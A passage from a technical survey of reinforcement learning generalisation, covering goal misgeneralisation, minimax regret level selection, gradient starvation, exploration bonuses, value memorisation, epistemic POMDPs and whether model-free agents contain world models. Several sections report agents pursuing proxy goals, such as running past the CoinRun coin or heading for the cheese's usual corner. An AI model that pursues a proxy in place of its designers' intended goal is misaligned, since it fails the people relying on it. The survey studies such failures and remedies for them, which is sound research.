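The last factor changes w only in the direction set by the goal's features. Learning stops when the goal's value v reaches 1/τ, because the first factor is then zero. The second training stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

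A simplified case shows why early goals persist. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, the agent never confuses them, every value starts at 0, and τ = 0.5. The goal then has to reach a value of 2.

- If the agent trains on a blue diamond, blue and diamond each rise to 1. If it then trains on a red cross, red and cross each rise to 1 as well. Nothing lowers blue or diamond, so both keep their value.
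- If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red and diamond each rise to 1. A red cross then already has a value of 1 and needs only 1 more, which its two features share. Red rises to 1.5 and cross to only 0.5.

In the first case, the agent would face a blue ring with a value of 1 and a black ring with a value of 0. The model predicts that the agent would reach the blue ring first in 58 per cent of episodes, the black ring first in 21 per cent, and neither in 21 per cent.

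Some of the real features are easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and the common starting value of w to the agents' choices, which required 57 numbers for all 298 agents together. The fitted learning strengths were 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. A red cross therefore gets about two thirds of its value from its shape, while a red diamond gets more of its value from its colour.

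The researchers measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. The model scored 0.153 on agents it had not been fitted to. Assigning equal probability to all three outcomes scored 0.368, and a version of the model that considered only the last training stage scored 0.207. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the full model also predicted the choices of agents with two stages fairly well.

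A version that ignored the order of the two stages scored 0.155, almost as well as the full model. In the simplified case, reversing the order of the red diamond and the red cross would change the result, and Brown and Young found such effects in their agents. But the goals an agent had trained on were far more useful for predicting most choices than the order in which it had trained on them.

The researchers used one algorithm, one network design and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. They have not tried the method on agents that learn Q-values, such as DQN. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which is convenient for coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals.

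### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

A designer could prevent the CoinRun failure by moving the coin in some training levels, but would have to know in advance that the coin's position matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a way to find such levels automatically.

Suppose the coin is at the end of 99 per cent of training levels and somewhere else in the other 1 per cent. An agent that gets the coin earns a return of 1, or slightly less if it is slow. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return on that level minus the policy's return.

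| Policy | Return, coin at the end | Return, coin moved | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fetches the coin slowly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Runs to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return but rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it stops at any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best. All three policies qualify, and running to the end even has a higher average than fetching the coin slowly. But running to the end earns nothing if the agent later meets only levels where the coin has been moved.

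The minimax regret criterion instead selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, regardless of how rarely the coin is moved. With the same tolerance of 0.02, it accepts both policies that fetch the coin and rules out running to the end, which has a maximum regret of 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument in general. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the levels that separate the two goals make up at most a share ε of training, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the proxy goal everywhere. This shows that the failure is possible, not that training will produce it. By contrast, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle have no regret anywhere, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum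 therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, including any it meets later.

Minimising regret is also different from maximising the worst return. If one level is impossible, every policy earns 0 there, so the worst return can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one. Every policy also has 0 regret on that level, so the level doesn't affect which policy minimises regret.

A training program approximates minimax regret by acting as an adversary that picks levels on which the agent has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution. Prioritised level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same and also randomly edits stored levels. All the agents learned with PPO, so any improvement came from the choice of levels and not from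 an explicit world model.

The researchers built three mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the agent could learn to go to the dish instead. The third had keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from a proxy such as the dish, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents on levels that separated the two.

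With domain randomisation, agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner maze and the keys maze until about 10 per cent of training levels separated the goals. In the dish maze, 1 per cent was enough. CoinRun agents succeeded with 2 per cent of coins displaced, but these results show that 2 per cent is not enough in every environment. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower shares.

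Both methods depend on finding the rare levels. Prioritised level replay can repeat a level with moved cheese only after the generator has produced one. In the main experiments, ACCEL also relied on the generator for these levels, because its edits could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals. When the edits could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original training levels included no such case. The designer still had to provide edits that could move the cheese and a reward that was correct on the edited levels.

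The adversary also needs a measure of how well the agent could have done. In one set of experiments, the researchers calculated the best possible return on each level exactly. With this information, agents trained with ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three mazes, even when only 1 training level in 100,000 separated the goals. A designer usually can't calculate the best return, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had ever earned on the level.

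In the keys maze, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than domain randomisation. The levels that distinguished the goals had many keys and few chests, but the agent seldom earned a high return on them by chance. Its best return was therefore only slightly above its usual return, so the estimated regret was low and the adversary passed over the levels that the agent most needed to practise.

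## Why does training produce policies that rely on accidental features?

The training reward did not determine whether agents learned to go to the cheese or to its usual corner, so something else about training must have determined it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why agents rely on accidental features like the corner and why they lose skill in altered games. Each explanation implies a change to training that should help if the explanation is correct, and researchers have tried most of these changes on model-free agents.

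### Features that agree in training

Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong were at exactly the same height throughout training, and consider policies that move the agent's paddle towards the height

w × (height of ball) + (1 − w) × (height of opponent's paddle)

In training, this gives the same height for every value of w, so all these policies make the same moves and earn the same return. Against the lazy opponent, only those with w close to 1 still hit the ball. Statisticians call such a problem underdetermined, because many answers fit the data equally well. The value of w an agent learns then depends on how its network learns.

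One influence is gradient starvation, in which a network stops learning a useful feature because it already gets the right answers from another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analysed features that differ in strength, which affects how fast a network learns them.

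Suppose a classifier has to choose between two answers, and two features always agree on the correct one. The strong feature adds 3w₁ to the score z of the correct answer and the weak feature adds w₂. Both weights start at zero, and the probability of the correct answer is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each training step changes the weights by

Δw₁ = 3η(1 − p) and Δw₂ = η(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 when the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 99 per cent, and both weights then almost stop changing. At that point z is about 4.6, of which the strong feature supplies 4.14 and the weak one 0.46. If the classifier later receives only the weak feature, it gives the correct answer a probability of 61 per cent. If the features disagree, it follows the strong one with about 98 per cent confidence. If it had trained on the weak feature alone, it would eventually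 have reached 99 per cent.

Policy-gradient updates shrink in a similar way as an action becomes more likely. If a policy uses the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities, reinforcing an action raises its score in proportion to 1 minus its probability. Once a Pong agent almost always makes the right move by following the paddle, it learns very little about the ball from its successes.

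*Gradient Starvation* tested the idea on image classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents. In one experiment, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of training images but only 10 per cent of test images. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that relied on shape could score at most 75 per cent. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1 per cent on the training images and 23.7 per cent on the test images.

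The researchers then added a penalty on the squared size of the network's output. This stops the network from becoming very confident because of one feature, so it can keep learning others. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent, although training accuracy fell to 70.0 per cent. The network still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours, it scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network. It did better in the full test because it had also learned shape.

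The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the test images to choose the size of the penalty. Colour was also more predictive than shape in training, so it made sense for the ordinary network to rely on it. The paper's theorem covers only very wide networks with two classes and two features.

Reinforcement learning shows some evidence of the same process. Brown and Young's agents learned less about a cross if they already pursued its colour. The CoinRun runs with a few displaced coins tested underdetermination directly. In those runs the two goals no longer earned the same reward, and agents ran past the coin less often.

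### States the agent seldom visits

A classifier usually learns from a fixed set of images, but a reinforcement learning agent's actions determine what it sees. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) showed that this can cause poor generalisation even without a neural network. Their agent used a table of Q-values in a 5 by 5 grid. In training it always started in one corner, with the goal four steps away along the edge. In the test it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight steps away.

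An agent that takes the highest-valued action and occasionally a random one soon learns the straight route. After that it seldom strays far, so its table entries for the distant corner remain poor. The researchers compared this with an agent that chose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in square s, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, after 1,000 steps an action tried once gets a bonus of 2.6, and one tried 100 times gets 0.26. The agent therefore keeps going back to actions it has rarely tried.

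Both agents quickly learned the best route from the usual start. Over 100 runs, the agent that explored at random did worse from the new start, and its results varied widely, while the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route from there. Misleading features cannot explain the difference, because the table has a separate entry for every square.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar weakness in an improved version of DQN. The researchers rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which a player walks along the lines of a grid, avoids five enemies, and scores the first time it covers each segment. Every game started the same way, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable. In one example, the researchers marked a single segment as covered before the game began, and the agent's reward fell by roughly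 a factor of ten, even though the change brought the player slightly closer to finishing the level.

When the researchers covered up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. Agents trained on these versions earned 77 and 90 per cent of the usual reward, so the changes had not made the game much harder. The researchers also tried removing enemies, but even an agent trained that way earned only 14 per cent of the usual reward, so a low score in that version is poor evidence of a failure to generalise.

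The most effective remedy was to begin each training episode with 50 random actions. This almost doubled the agent's reward both in the altered games and when it took over from a human player partway through. Training longer on the ordinary game slightly reduced the agent's reward in the altered ones.

Random actions are a crude way to explore, but an agent that learns from images can't easily count its visits to each state because it rarely sees the same image twice. Jiang and colleagues instead gave one network several sets of output weights, each with a different random start, and added a bonus for actions whose Q-values differed between the sets. Each set predicted a range of possible returns instead of an average, so the method could distinguish differences due to lack of experience from variation that more experience would not remove, such as uncertainty about which level the agent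 is in.

The researchers trained this agent, called EDE, on 200 levels of each Procgen game. On new levels, its median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the DQN variant they had built it on. Exploring wherever total uncertainty was high made DQN worse, so it mattered which kind of uncertainty guided exploration. But better exploration can also help an agent learn the training levels, and some of EDE's advantage may come from that.

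EDE also did well in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. It scored 11.7 per cent after a million steps, compared with 4.3 per cent for Rainbow, the same kind of agent with ordinary exploration, and 10.0 per cent for the model-based DreamerV2. Crafter has no separate set of test worlds, so this result measures learning from varied worlds rather than coping with a change after training.

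These methods can't train an agent in states that no action leads to. *Explore-Go* (2024) calls a new task reachable if it shares its states and rewards with the training tasks, and unreachable if it contains states the agent cannot see in training. Starting from the far corner of the grid is a reachable task. Amidar with a segment covered in advance is unreachable, because a normal game never starts that way. An agent could learn to act perfectly in every reachable state and still do arbitrarily badly on an unreachable task.

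Exploration can nevertheless help with unreachable tasks. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) compares practice in additional states to data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training data. The Explore-Go method starts every training episode with pure exploration, then trains the agent to solve the task from wherever it ends up. This is a more deliberate version of the random actions in Amidar. Unlike EDE, Explore-Go also works with algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's experience. *Explore-Go* reports improved performance on unreachable tasks.

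### Values that require recognising the level

Exploration changes which states an agent learns about, and the quantity it learns to predict can also encourage memorisation. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Their first screens show the same arrangement of objects on different backgrounds, and the agent should move right in both. A trained PPO agent finished one level in 24 steps and the other in 50.

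Finishing either level earns a reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the first screen is 10 × 0.99²³, or 7.9, in the short level and 10 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 6.1, in the long one. The agent doesn't need the background to choose an action, but it does need it to estimate the return accurately, because nothing else on the screen shows how long the level is. PPO agents commonly use one network for both the policy and the value estimate. Training the estimate therefore makes the network encode details of particular levels, and the policy may come to depend on them.

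The value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels were consistent with this. They rose almost in a straight line over the course of a Ninja level, as if the network could predict how many steps remained, while the estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In further tests, agents trained on more levels predicted their returns less accurately but scored higher on new levels. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because adding levels would make returns harder to predict and improve generalisation even if neither affected the other.

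Changing the network is a better test. Simply giving the policy its own network does not work, because the policy gradient is too noisy to teach a network useful features from images. In their method, DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to predict the advantage as well, and used a second network to predict the value. The advantage is a relative measure, so it should depend less on the length of the level.

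DAAC scored 62 per cent more than PPO on new Procgen levels. In four games, the researchers also tested two alternatives. One used separate networks but still had the policy network predict the value, and the other used a single network to predict both the value and the advantage. Both did worse than DAAC, which supports the researchers' explanation, although they acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

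Temporal-difference learning may add to the problem. This is the family of methods, including Q-learning, that corrects one estimate by using the estimate for the next state. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured how far learning about one state affects another. Their measure, called interference, is the product of two gradients:

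ρ = ∇J₁ · ∇J₂

J₁ and J₂ are the network's errors on two examples. If ρ is positive, an update that reduces one error also reduces the other. If ρ is zero, as in a table where each update changes a single entry, the network learns nothing about one example from the other.

In Atari games, a Q-learning update improved the estimates for nearby moments less than a tenth as much as supervised training did. The researchers suspected that this was because the network was learning from its own estimates, so they varied how much the targets relied on these estimates rather than on the rewards that followed. Gradients at neighbouring moments of Ms. Pac-Man became more similar as the targets relied more on actual rewards. But gradient similarity measures how learning spreads within a game, not how well the agent scores on new levels. In a separate task, low interference tended to accompany a large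 generalisation gap, though the pattern was weak when the researchers pooled their results.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a possible reason. It finds that temporal-difference learning first fits the parts of the value function that change abruptly between states. This encourages the network to treat states separately, like entries in a table. In networks trained with policy gradients, however, an update for one state had a large effect on the policy in others. As a remedy, the paper studies distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of an agent that has finished training.

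Weak generalisation in temporal-difference learning cannot fully explain the Atari failures. PPO adjusts its policy with policy gradients, but it lost to the lazy Pong opponent as badly as DQN did.

### Uncertainty in an unfamiliar level

An agent might also fail because training never teaches it what to do when it is unsure. Suppose an agent faces two doors in a new level and can keep trying until it finds the exit. Given what it learned in other levels, the first door has a 0.7 probability of leading to the exit and the second has a 0.3 probability. A wrong door leaves the agent where it was. The table compares four ways to choose a door.

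| Rule | Success within five tries | Average number of tries, without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the first door | 70% | Never succeeds in 30% of levels |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 97% | 2 |
| Take the first door with probability 0.6 each time | 97% | 1.92 |
| Try the first door, then the second | 100% | 1.3 |

More tries don't help the agent that always takes the first door, because it makes the same mistake every time. The agent that flips a coin fails only if it picks the wrong door five times in a row, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Trying each door once is best, but the agent has to remember which doors it has tried.

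Ordinary training does not favour this behaviour. If the agent has learned the correct door in every training level, it never needs a second try, and choosing a door at random would lower its return. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a robot that feeds otters. The robot can find the otters by looking through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or by reading a map. It learns to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so it stops looking through windows. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of the maps in new zoos, it does worse there than it would have done by looking through windows.

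"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" describes the problem as an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the whole state. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. The screen may contain all the necessary information, but the agent has seen too few levels to interpret it with certainty.

Let D be the agent's training experience and P(M | D) the probability that M is the true environment given that experience. Each episode begins with a random draw of M from this distribution, and the agent must act without knowing which environment it is in. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average return over these episodes equals its expected return in the test. The door example has two possible environments, one for each door that could be correct.

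An ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. In the epistemic POMDP, the best policy generally needs a memory, and the best policy without one may have to choose actions at random. For the doors, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best memoryless policy chooses each door with probability proportional to the square root of the belief that it is the right one. For beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, the square roots are 0.837 and 0.548, so the probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40, as in the third row of the table.

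To test this, they turned a collection of clothing images into a guessing game in which an agent sees an image and picks one of ten labels. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and another try at the same image, up to 20 tries. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 images kept repeating its first guess even when that guess was wrong. If such an agent recognised 90 per cent of new images, it would make 20 wrong guesses on each of the others, an average of two per image across the whole set. An agent that ruled out each wrong label would make at most nine wrong guesses on any image.

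Two other agents did better than DQN on new images, although all three did equally well in training. After a first mistake, one guessed at random and the other worked through the labels in order of probability. A lack of experience with the training images cannot explain DQN's failure, because the researchers had put every possible guess for every training image into its replay buffer.

They also designed a remedy called LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on different random selections of the training levels. For each action, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the only available actions are "left" and "right". If two policies give "left" a probability of 0.9 and the other two give "right" 0.9, the combined policy gives each action 0.5. If all four give "left" 0.9, so does the combined policy. The agent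 therefore acts more randomly where the policies disagree, and they are more likely to disagree in unfamiliar situations. A penalty during training keeps the four policies from drifting too far from the combined policy.

LEEP beat PPO on new levels of three Procgen games and matched it on a fourth. After training on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO did worse on new levels than its untrained starting policy, but LEEP did not. Four policies without the penalty improved on PPO by less than LEEP did. Keshari's later results also fit this explanation, since his Miner agents did better than chance on new levels only when they sampled their actions.

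Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a reliable substitute, because an agent should still act decisively where the right action is clear. Having a model would not necessarily help either. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the failure affects any method that treats the environment as a single known Markov decision process. For example, a planner that acted only on its best guess about the doors would also try the first one forever.

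### Comparing the remedies

Training on more levels reduces the generalisation gap, but that is consistent with all of these explanations. More levels break accidental correlations between features, expose the agent to more kinds of states, make returns harder to memorise and leave the agent less to guess. *DRED* (2024) proposes generating more levels with a model trained on a limited original set. Narrower changes to training are more useful for telling the causes apart.

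Raileanu and Fergus compared several methods on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels and ten runs per game. The scores below are scaled separately for training levels and new levels so that PPO scores 100 on each. The difference between the two columns is therefore not the generalisation gap.

| Method | Main change | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-FM | Distorts images with a random network layer | 88 | 78 |
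| Prioritised level replay | Repeats levels with more left to learn | 107 | 128 |
| UCB-DrAC | Augments images | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | Trains the policy and value partly separately | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | Separates the value network and predicts the advantage | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | Also removes signs of progress through the level | 132 | 164 |

UCB-DrAC trains the policy and value estimate to stay the same when the image changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Its success suggests that accidental visual features cause part of the problem. But Rand-FM, which also tries to make the agent ignore appearance, did worse than PPO, so the kind of alteration matters. A designer also has to know which changes are harmless. Recolouring images might prepare an agent for a red boxer but would not teach one to cross a road full of parked cars.

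The best evidence for memorised values is that PPG did better than DAAC on the training levels and worse on new ones. A method that only learned faster should do better on both. IDAAC's extra step added only 1.4 points on new levels, well within the variation between runs.

EDE's average score on new levels was close to IDAAC's, and its median was higher. Jiang and colleagues focused on exploration and largely kept the existing way of learning returns, so narrow experience seems to matter as well. These gains may overlap, and no experiment combined all the remedies in one agent, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes. Most of the new levels also came from the same generators as the training levels, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if the rules of the game changed.

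## Do model-free agents contain a model of their environment?

DAAC, EDE and LEEP all improve generalisation without giving the agent an explicit model. A network that learns only to predict returns or choose actions could still pick up information about how its environment works. If someone can recover this information, the agent has an implicit world model.

This suggests another explanation for the failures after small changes: the agents do contain a model of their environment, but it is accurate only under the conditions of training. That explanation can be right only if the agents contain a model and use it.

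### What Q-values reveal about a maze

With one goal and γ = 0.9, every move that ends three steps from the goal has a Q-value of 0.729, so nobody could draw a map of the nine-square maze from the agent's table. Many different environments produce the same values, a problem researchers call value equivalence.

The table becomes much more informative if the agent also learns Q-values for a second goal, reaching the top left corner, A3. Here is the Q-value of a move that lands on each square, for each goal.

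| Move lands on | Goal C3 | Goal A3 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| A2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| A3 | 0.81 | 1 |
| B1 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| B3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| C2 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| C3 | 1 | 0.81 |

The move "up" from A1 has a value of 0.729 for the first goal and 0.9 for the second. Only A2 has this pair of values, so "up" must lead there. Every square has a different pair, so the two sets of Q-values show where each move leads, except for moves out of the two goal corners. The agent has only one value for each of those moves because reaching a goal ends the episode.

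Letcher and colleagues turned this kind of inference into an algorithm called P-learning. It uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the states it may lead to:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g) ]

Here g is the goal, V(s′, g) is the return the agent expects from the next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Q-learning takes the environment as given and adjusts Q until the two sides agree, whereas P-learning takes a trained agent's Q-values as given and adjusts P. It starts with a guess at the transition probabilities, calculates the right-hand side, and changes the guess to reduce the squared difference from the left-hand side. The researcher needs the agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions, but no record of where its actions led.

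### How many goals are enough?

The inference is harder when actions have random outcomes. Suppose "up" from A1 now reaches A2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A1. For the goal C3, its Q-value is 0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.656, or about 0.714. A 0.24 probability of landing on C2 and a 0.76 probability of staying put would give about the same Q-value. Each goal gives the researcher one equation, but every square has an unknown probability, so the researcher generally needs as many goals as there are states. If an action can lead only to N known squares, N − 1 goals are enough for almost all reward functions.

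A single goal can be enough when nothing is random, but the original maze's reward doesn't work because it leaves exact ties between moves. If stepping onto A2 carried a penalty of 0.01 and stepping onto B1 a penalty of 0.02, "up" from A1 would be worth 0.719 and "right" 0.709. Different penalties for the other squares would break the remaining ties.

Letcher and colleagues prove that almost every reward function does this. If someone drew the reward for each state at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie would be zero. The rewards that people write, such as 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, are often exceptions. Even without a tie, a tiny difference helps only if the agent's Q-values are precise. In the example, the two moves differ by 0.01, so errors of 0.005 could hide the difference.

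The researchers tested P-learning in FourRooms, a grid with 68 open squares in four connected rooms. They trained agents with PQN, a relative of DQN, and recovered a model from each agent's Q-values. Then they planned routes in the recovered model for two new tasks, in which stepping onto certain squares ended the episode without reward.

| Version | What a move does | Training goals | Return from planning in the recovered model |
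|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always goes the intended way | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes the intended way half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four squares send the agent to a random place in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The researchers made the first two versions easier for the algorithm. In the deterministic version, they subtracted a different random amount from the reward on each square, which broke the ties. In the windy version, they built in the constraint that a move could only lead to a neighbouring square or leave the agent where it was. The teleporting version had neither aid, and 20 goals is less than a third of the 68 the theory requires.

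### Accurate models from rough values

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring its fingertip to any of four target positions. The agents' Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, where 0 would be perfect. The model recovered from these Q-values had an error of 0.00012. Planning in this model gave nearly optimal results on three new tasks. One of them required the joints to reach a particular velocity, although the agents had earned reward only for position.

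Some of this accuracy may come from the extraction method. Where the Q-values don't fully determine the model, P-learning's result depends on its initial estimate. In Reacher, the initial estimate was that the arm hardly moves, which is probably close to the truth over one short time step. But a model in which the arm stayed still would be useless for planning, so the successful plans are stronger evidence that the agent contains a model than the small error is.

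The researchers also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten times each, and compared the agents' returns with the errors in their recovered models. The rank correlation was −0.98, so ranking the networks by return gives nearly the same order as ranking them by model accuracy. This doesn't show that better models caused the higher returns, because more accurate Q-values could improve both the agent's choices and the model that P-learning calculates from them.

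In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues compared an agent trained to reach certain positions with one trained to reach certain velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. However, the same method extracted both models, so it may also have contributed to the errors they share.

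### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

P-learning can find a model in particular agents, but it doesn't show that an agent must have one to perform well. People often cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) objects that the theorem proves only that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as taking the same action in every state.

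A stronger theorem covers agents that cope with changes to their environment. An example illustrates the idea of the proof. Each morning an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and it scores 1 if the decision suits the weather and 0 if it does not. A researcher who wants to know what the agent's policy encodes about rain can announce changes to the weather and watch how the decision changes.

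Suppose the announcement is that, with probability q, something will keep the day dry whatever the weather would otherwise have been. If the usual chance of rain is p, the chance is now (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent carries the umbrella as long as this is above 0.5. If the agent leaves the umbrella at home once q passes 0.375, then (1 − 0.375)p = 0.5, so the usual chance of rain must be 0.8.

The same method can show what causes rain. If the researcher announces that the sky will also be forced to cloud over, and the agent then keeps the umbrella until q reaches 0.44, clouds must raise the chance of rain to about 0.9. If forcing a barometer to read "low" does not change the switching point, the barometer does not cause rain, even though low readings and rain usually occur together.

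Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal network, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. They consider changes that set or transform individual variables, either with certainty or with some probability. If an agent acts optimally after every such change, its decisions determine the whole network of variables that influence its score. This holds for almost all environments in which the right decision depends on how those variables behave. If the agent's regret is at most a small δ, its decisions determine an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal network can work out a good decision after any of these changes.

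The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, but it also covers agents that cope without being told, because they could cope just as well by ignoring the information. A more important restriction is that the agent's decisions must not affect its score by changing the environment. Carrying an umbrella is allowed because it does not affect the rain, but moving through a maze is not, because each move determines where the agent is next. The proof therefore does not cover game-playing agents. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended to them, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended it to sequential decisions.

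The lazy opponent in Pong is the kind of change the theorem covers, because it holds one variable constant, the height of the opponent's paddle. But the theorem applies only to agents that cope with such changes. The Pong agents did not, so the theorem cannot show whether they contain a causal model.

### Must a general agent have a predictive model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a second theorem, which keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. It applies to agents that receive a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

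In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. In the slippery-move example, "up" from A1 succeeds with a probability of 0.8. The agent has to try the move ten times, returning to A1 after each attempt, and can aim for either at most r successes or more than r. The two goals require different first moves, so the agent's first move shows which one it is pursuing.

A perfect agent chooses the more likely option. With r = 7, "more than seven" has a probability of 0.68, so the agent chooses that. With r = 8, "at most eight" has a probability of 0.62, so it switches. A perfect agent would switch at this point only if the move's success rate were between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at r = 80, which narrows the range to between 0.794 and 0.804. A researcher who repeats this for every state, action and next state can recover the whole transition function without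 looking inside the agent or observing the environment.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability P̂ is still at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound shrinks as n grows, even for an agent that often fails. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy, that the rules stay the same, and that every state is reachable from every other.

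The argument depends on long goals, because an agent can act optimally on goals that concern only the next step without encoding any transition probabilities. It has to pick the action most likely to produce the desired state, but it doesn't have to encode how likely that is.

Competence at every goal is a demanding condition, so the researchers also tested agents that didn't meet it. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, all their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem's bound suggests. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for a recoverable model but probably stricter than necessary.

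Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They mean that a competent policy must encode a model of its environment. A model-free training algorithm such as Q-learning could still produce such a policy, including the implicit model.

### Models with accurate and inaccurate parts

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. It proves that any suboptimal agent of a standard type will fall below any fixed level of performance on some goal with enough steps, because small weaknesses compound over a long sequence. If an agent is 99 per cent as likely as the best possible agent to complete one step, it is only 37 per cent as likely to complete that step 100 times in a row.

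They therefore test the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For each transition, they construct goals whose best chance of success depends only on the probability of that transition. If the agent's choices between these goals are consistent with the true probability, they certify the transition. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

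For a move that succeeds with a probability of 0.8, and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Depth of goals | Bound from Richens and colleagues | Bound from Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

The newer bound is much tighter for goals of moderate depth. For very deep goals, the older bound is slightly tighter because it keeps shrinking as depth increases, while the newer bound has a second term that does not depend on depth.

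In a 625-state maze, the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An average over the whole model would have hidden this difference.

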